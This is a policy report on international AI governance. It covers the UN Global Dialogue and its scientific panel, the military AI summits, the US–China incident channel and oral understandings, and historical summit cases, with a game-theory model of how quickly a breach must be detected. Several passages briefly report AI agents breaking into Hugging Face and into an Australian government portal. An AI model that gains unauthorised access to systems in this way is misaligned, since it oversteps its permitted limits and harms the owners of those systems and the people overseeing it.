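UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and settled its terms in August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, 22 months after the decision to create it, whereas Britain organised the Bletchley summit in about five months. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue by consensus, but it can only discuss civilian uses of AI and cannot make rules.

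Sources differ on how many people attended. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the official summary counts more than 3,000 participants and 163 country delegations, with over 60 ministers. The higher figure may include people who registered but did not attend.

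The participants' aims had already differed widely during the preparations. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*). Governments also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but EJIL: Talk! found that the statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights.

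The meeting's main product was an 18-page summary that the two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. Because it records their own view of the discussion, no government had to accept it. They found convergence on four points:

- AI has great promise for development but also carries risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Governments should protect human rights, and children in particular.
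- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Probably no government would object to any of these. EJIL: Talk! concludes that the statements offered very little on keeping AI from threatening peace and security, and that wider access to the technology is the one theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects more from the second meeting, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, where the next chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. It also acknowledges that the universal membership which gives the Dialogue legitimacy makes agreement harder. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the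 World Together on AI?* (2026).

The United States let the Dialogue's founding resolution pass without a vote, but a month later Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the list of members for the UN's new scientific panel on AI passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. American and Chinese officials attended the Dialogue in July. Komaitis (2026) writes in *The Internet Had a North Star* that both countries were reluctant to make collective commitments there. His article is an opinion piece, but the chairs' summary records no such commitment by either country.

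Even the UN system sometimes uses small invited groups. Days after the Dialogue, the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of some 40 heads of state, UN leaders and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker reports that academics and campaigners protested at having no seat on it. The commission is supposed to widen access to AI and build trust, and has no regulatory role.

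### Two scientific reports

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The panel's chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue, and plans a fuller one for 2027.

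Bengio already led a similar project, the International AI Safety Report, which covers the science of AI risk. Governments had agreed at Bletchley to commission it, and the UK Government said at the time that a panel with representatives of the participating countries would advise him. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit in 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

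| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
| Authors | About 100 experts led by Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as chairs |
| Role of governments | About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN named advisers | The General Assembly appointed the members |
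| Full editions so far | Two | None |

The Safety Report can go into more depth because it covers one subject and has more authors for it than the UN panel has for its seven, which range from the science of AI to education, farming and child safety. The UN panel answers to every government, including the many that did not name anyone to advise on the Safety Report, and its members come from every region. That should make it harder for a government to dismiss the panel's findings as the work of a few rich countries.

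The preliminary UN report reached much the same conclusions about the main risks as the Safety Report. It found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and warned that by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Because Bengio helped to lead both projects, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. Still, 40 people from very different countries put their names to the warning, so catastrophic risk stayed in the science despite the wider membership, which had removed it from the summit declarations.

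Neither group can make a company hand over data, so both depend heavily on published research and on what developers choose to disclose. Scientific agreement also does not guarantee political support. The United States backed the Safety Report's first full edition but not its second.

### The military AI summits

The UN Dialogue leaves out military AI, which has had its own summits. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" there. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not.

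At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined to sign, and Russia did not sign either. The declaration is not legally binding and sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and risk assessment and testing.

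Over three years, the texts became more detailed and lost their most important supporters. This looks like the trade-off between breadth and depth, except that the countries which dropped out were the ones with the largest military AI programmes. A declaration by 35 countries may still influence how their own armed forces buy and test such systems, and Ukraine is using AI in an actual war. It does nothing to limit competition between Washington and Beijing. (The American refusal came in the same month as the signature in New Delhi, which asked for much less.)

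### Proposals for a more permanent series

Velasco and colleagues, a group of 30 authors convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed splitting each summit into two tracks, one small and one large. The small track would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries with strong AI industries, expertise or regulation, and the leading companies would attend, perhaps as observers. The large track, open to many more countries, would discuss how AI could serve the public. A small permanent staff would keep records and follow up on commitments, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan together.

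The paper's possible list for the first track has 15 countries and the EU. It includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country from Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended the Bletchley summit. A group this small would be easier to manage, but it would also confirm the complaint that a few rich states set the agenda. The plan would also give AI companies a privileged place, and one of the paper's main co-authors worked for Google DeepMind.

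Ó hÉigeartaigh would go further and separate the subjects altogether. He argued after the Paris summit that combining extreme risk, economic growth and inclusion in one summit would produce weak results on all three, and that work on the most advanced models needed its own channels between governments and technical experts. The difficulty is that leaders who may spend an hour on safety at a summit offering investment and publicity might not travel for a meeting on safety alone.

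Governments have adopted little of the Oxford Martin plan.

| Proposal | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Keep advanced AI as the core subject | New Delhi chose a much wider agenda |
| Two tracks with different members | No formal division |
| A small permanent staff | None by March 2026, according to Hickok and colleagues |
| Three successive hosts plan together | Some overlap: Britain co-hosted Seoul and India co-chaired Paris |
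| Choose each host two years ahead | Switzerland's role was confirmed only 16 months ahead |
| Meet every year, with smaller meetings in between | The gap has grown from under 7 months to 16 |
| Regular contact with the UN | The 2027 summit will adjoin a UN technology conference |

The longer gap matters because AI has changed quickly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the last summit had been five months earlier and the next was 11 months away. That September, the United States and China announced their own channel for AI incidents, outside the summits and the UN.

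The next summit will be in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, said Switzerland wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue (NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*). This could revive some of the Oxford Martin ideas. The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and the trustworthy, safe use of AI, so safety is at least back in the programme. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host the 2028 summit, but Hickok and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that this was still unconfirmed.

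To limit costs, Switzerland decided not to hold a meeting of heads of state and government in Geneva, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. The budget is about 6 million francs. Officials and scientists may get more done without the ceremony, but Velasco and colleagues listed national leaders' involvement among the reasons the early summits got results.

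## What a single summit can and cannot do

The AI summits have no permanent staff, but each has so far led to another. Some meetings of leaders have less follow-up. A single summit, in the strict sense, has no agreed successor, no staff to continue its work and no means of checking what participants do afterwards. Few meetings lack all three, but several have come close.

### What leaders can do in one meeting

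A summit gives officials a deadline for having something to announce, which is probably why several AI companies published safety frameworks days before the Paris summit. Leaders can also overrule their officials and quickly give up a position that a ministry may have defended for years because nobody in it had the authority to drop it. And they can tell each other directly what they want and fear.

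Assurances given at a summit are weaker evidence of intent than they may seem to the people in the room, because a leader who intends to break a promise will say much the same as one who intends to keep it. In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT repeated this on 3 January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never experienced.

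### The argument against relying on one

The case against relying on a single summit runs as follows:

1. Most of what leaders promise concerns what their countries will do later.
2. Once the leaders have gone home, breaking a promise may pay.
3. With no later meeting and no monitor, a breach costs little.
4. The technology will change, so a promise that suits both countries today may suit neither in three years.

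The promises will probably lapse if all of this is true, but it isn't always. A country may carry out its promise at once, for example by shipping its uranium abroad, so that its later conduct matters much less. Cheating may bring no benefit, as with a crisis hotline that both sides want. Or the promise may concern something other states can see for themselves, such as a missile silo.

No summit is really a one-off, since governments deal with each other all the time. If China broke a promise on AI, the United States could punish it over trade, and China could do the same if the United States broke one. A breach therefore usually has consequences, but only once the other government finds out about it, so the threat of punishment deters less the longer detection takes.

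### How quickly a breach must come to light

We can calculate the limit using the two-state game from the beginning of this report. In each period, both states get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races while the other holds back gets 5. Suppose the states play repeatedly with no fixed end, and each values a payoff in the next period at a fraction *d* of the same payoff today. A state that cheats goes undetected for *k* periods, after which both states race forever.

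A state that always holds back gets 3 in every period, which is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

A state that cheats gets 5 for *k* periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth

(5 − 4d^k) ÷ (1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or

d^k ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

| Weight on the next period (*d*) | Longest delay in detection that still supports restraint |
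|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period |
| 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 0.95 | 13 periods |

At *d* = 0.9, for example, 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, so the other state has to discover the cheating within six periods. If nobody ever discovers it, *d*ᵏ falls towards zero and cheating is the better choice for any state that values the future less than the present.

Uncertainty about the future shortens the time limit for detection. If there is a 20% chance in each period that the two governments stop dealing with each other altogether, the effective weight on the next period drops from 0.9 to 0.72, and detection has to come within two periods. New technology can also shorten the limit. If an advance raised the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 9, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and at *d* = 0.9 the limit would again be two periods.

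The numbers are only illustrative, and the model makes restraint look easier to sustain by assuming that the cheated state retaliates fully and for ever. The length of a period also depends on the technology. A state needed years to gain an advantage by building extra battleships, but it might gain one from better software within months.

### Reykjavik, 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11–12 October 1986, less than two weeks after announcing the meeting. They discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and at one point all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev would agree only if the United States confined its work on space-based missile defences to the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

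Fourteen months later they signed the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

American and Soviet delegations had been negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in Geneva since 1981, apart from a break of more than a year after the Soviet side walked out. They had spent much of that time arguing over whether to count British and French missiles, and over Soviet missiles in Asia. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev dropped the demand to count the British and French missiles. He and Reagan also agreed on zero for Europe and 100 warheads for each side elsewhere, which the final treaty reduced to zero everywhere.

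Officials worked through the night between the summit's two days. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, led the Soviet group and could make concessions that diplomats in Geneva could not. By morning the two sides had agreed to limit long-range forces to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. The 1991 START treaty contains the same two numbers.

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles wait for one on missile defence. The American delegation was able to present a draft treaty in Geneva within days because its lawyers and weapons experts had been working on the subject for years. They then spent most of 1987 on the inspection rules.

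The leaders contributed the political concessions, and the delegations turned them into a treaty. Reykjavik may not have been necessary for the treaty, though. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and to remove the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory in minutes, so he might have made the same concessions by letter a year later. Reykjavik was also part of a series of meetings, not strictly a single summit. The two leaders had agreed in Geneva the year before to visit each other's countries, and they met in Iceland to prepare for the first visit.

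### Singapore and Hanoi, 2018–19

President Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore on 12 June 2018 after much less preparation. They signed a statement of about 400 words that committed North Korea to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". It did not define denuclearization, set a date, list any weapons or give inspectors a role. IAEA inspectors had last worked in North Korea in 2009. The two leaders promised further talks at the earliest possible date but did not name one.

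Trump also used a leader's power to overrule officials. He announced after the meeting that he would stop large military exercises with South Korea, which surprised the South Korean government.

Six weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, told the Senate that North Korea was still producing material for bombs. This did not clearly breach the summit statement, which did not mention production. The argument above leaves out the possibility that such activity can come to light quickly and still have no consequences because the promise was too vague to forbid it.

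The two leaders met again in Hanoi on 27–28 February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the UN lifted its most damaging sanctions. The American side wanted him to give up other sites as well, and the leaders left early without signing anything. Their officials had held only a few weeks of serious talks beforehand, and the North Korean negotiators reportedly had no authority to discuss the nuclear programme. Trump and Kim met once more, at the Korean border in June. Talks between officials in Sweden that October broke down after a day. North Korea resumed tests of long-range missiles in 2022.

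At both Reykjavik and Hanoi, the leaders asked for more than the other side would give. After Reykjavik, delegations resumed work on drafts they had developed over years, but after Hanoi, negotiators had hardly any draft to work from. This comparison does not prove that better preparation would have made the talks with North Korea succeed. Kim may never have intended to give up his weapons, and the 1994 deal with his father's government eventually collapsed even though inspectors were monitoring the frozen plants.

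The meetings did have some results. North Korea returned 55 boxes of remains from the Korean War, and it kept to a pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests for several years. Kim had announced the pause in April 2018, before he met Trump, though he may have done so with the meeting in mind.

### The conventions after Chernobyl

Governments can move quickly after a disaster if they want the same thing. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. In early May the leaders of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, called for an international agreement on reporting nuclear accidents. Experts met in Vienna for about four weeks that summer. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, a special session of the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. One requires a state to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how states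 can request and offer help. The notification convention took effect a month later.

Leaders supplied urgency but did not negotiate the texts. Much of the speed was due to the IAEA, which had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, so the experts did not have to start from nothing. The agency also had the staff to organise the talks and a body that could adopt the results.

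The subject also made agreement easier. A state gains little by hiding a large accident when its neighbours can measure the fallout, and almost every government wants to be told about accidents elsewhere.

The state where an accident happens judges whether the release is serious enough to report, which weakens the duty to notify. In the autumn of 2017, instruments across much of Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. Scientists who compared the measurements traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant at Mayak. Russia denied having an accident there. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the convention may not have applied, but nobody could require Russia to let outsiders investigate.

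Rules on how safely a country must run its reactors would have required far more of governments than a duty to report accidents. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It sets general principles and relies on members to review one another's reports every three years.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the best-known alternative to a single summit, began as a modest agreement. When governments met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but were still arguing about its cause. The protocol covered eight chemicals. It froze consumption of the five main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, at the 1986 level, then required cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998.

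Later projections showed that under the 1987 limits alone, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising well into this century. But the protocol also created several ways to strengthen those limits.

The parties had to reassess the limits at least every four years, using scientific and technical advice. The technical panels that advised them included engineers from industries that used the chemicals, who could say where substitutes already worked.

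The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet regularly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs in developed countries by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

The protocol's trade measures required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. A country that stayed out risked losing both its suppliers and its customers.

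If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers, and the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. The parties have always reached consensus on these changes, but a government that objects knows the others could outvote it. Adding new chemicals still requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

This arrangement addresses most of the objections to single summits. The parties could respond when the science and technology changed, and a state tempted to cheat knew it would face the others again at the next meeting.

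Detection has been slower. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2013, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where manufacturers had been using it to make insulating foam. China cracked down on illegal producers, and global emissions had fallen back by 2019. The breach went unexplained for about five years, but it gave China's government little or no benefit, and the other parties had an established place to raise the matter.

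Ozone was also an easier problem than most. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and several of them expected to sell the substitutes. The climate convention has annual meetings, a permanent staff and a much larger scientific panel, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since its parties first met in 1995. Regular meetings let willing governments do more over time but don't persuade the others to act. The most advanced AI models, like CFCs, have few producers, but those producers have no harmless substitute they would rather sell.

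### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Repeated meetings do not guarantee that anyone follows up on AI. American and Chinese officials held a round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold a second before President Biden left office.

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This probably helped, since they disagree most about chips. Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

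China confirmed this in its own statement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version keeps "AI". The American version also puts the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese version "in" November.

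The match is useful evidence because the two governments sometimes describe their meetings differently. After the May summit, the White House claimed that Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by the term.

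Neither government wants an ambitious dialogue. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking but that AI should be governed mainly through the UN (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

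An incident channel is the kind of agreement a summit can produce well. As with the Chernobyl conventions, states share warnings under it but stay free to build what they like. If a cyberattack was an accident, both countries would want to know before they retaliated.

But the two governments have agreed only that the channel should exist. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, Bessent still described the channel only in outline, as a way for each country to alert the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would run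 the channel or what should happen after a warning.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

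Triolo's first condition may be the most important, because governments cannot use a channel between them to warn each other about an incident that neither has been told about. OpenAI took at least 72 days to tell Australia that one of its models had entered a government portal, and for much of that time the company itself did not know.

Warnings may also be hard to believe. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that had launched an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, and the other side would have no way to check. The channel is therefore a confidence-building measure, the term Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used for the wider dialogue. He thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

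A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking about AI before they face an emergency.

Their navies and air forces already have something like this. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai on 18–20 November under a long-standing arrangement on safety at sea. They reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft that year and agreed on the agenda for a 2027 meeting (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026)). The AI dialogue has no agreed rules to review. Politics can interrupt even the military talks: China suspended them in August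 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives and resumed them only in 2024.

The next round of the AI dialogue between the United States and China was due on 27 November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, says the two countries were preparing it through their trade talks. It counts the September meeting, which Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired, as the first round. Neither government appears to have announced any result from the November round by early December.

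Running the dialogue through the trade talks gives it senior leaders and regular contact but also exposes it to the dispute over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that more tension is likely before the January deadline for the two countries' trade truce.

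### The understanding on military AI

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

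Xi's published remarks were more general. He called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). His remarks are compatible with Bessent's account but do not mention military operations. Trump separately told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

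The leaders did put other things in writing that day. They and Putin issued a declaration that repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence about nuclear war and promised talks on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

| US–China outcome | How the governments announced it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | In writing, by both | Any follow-up or means of checking |
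| AI dialogue, September 2026 | In writing, by both | Published agenda and rules |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | In writing, by both | Definition of an incident, named staff, procedure |
| Human involvement in major military operations, November 2026 | Orally, by the United States | Agreed text, definitions, means of checking |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Orally, by the United States | Content and timetable |

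The argument against single summits applies strongly to the military understanding, because it concerns future conduct and a country may gain by breaking it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. An army that waits for an officer's approval could lose that advantage. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes this will expect to gain a lot by breaking a promise that slows his own side.

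A breach would also be very hard to detect. Satellites can show that a drone attacked a target, but not whether a person approved the attack. In the model, the delay before detection could therefore be unlimited, and if it is, restraint is not the better choice for a government that values the future any less than the present. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

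It is also unclear what would count as a breach. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, an officer could authorise a week of automated attacks, and both governments could say they had kept their word.

The November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi was much narrower. Each government wrote in its own summary of their meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also had no way to check compliance, and Biden left office two months later. But it probably needed less checking, because a government has little reason to let software start a nuclear war on its own. For the same reason, the agreement may have changed little about how either country behaved.

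If both governments want the wider limit that Bessent described, the dialogue would be a natural place to write it down. Their officials would have to decide which operations count as major and when a person must approve them. A written rule would still be very hard to verify, but each army could at least train its officers to follow it, and each government could ask about a specific practice that seemed to break it.
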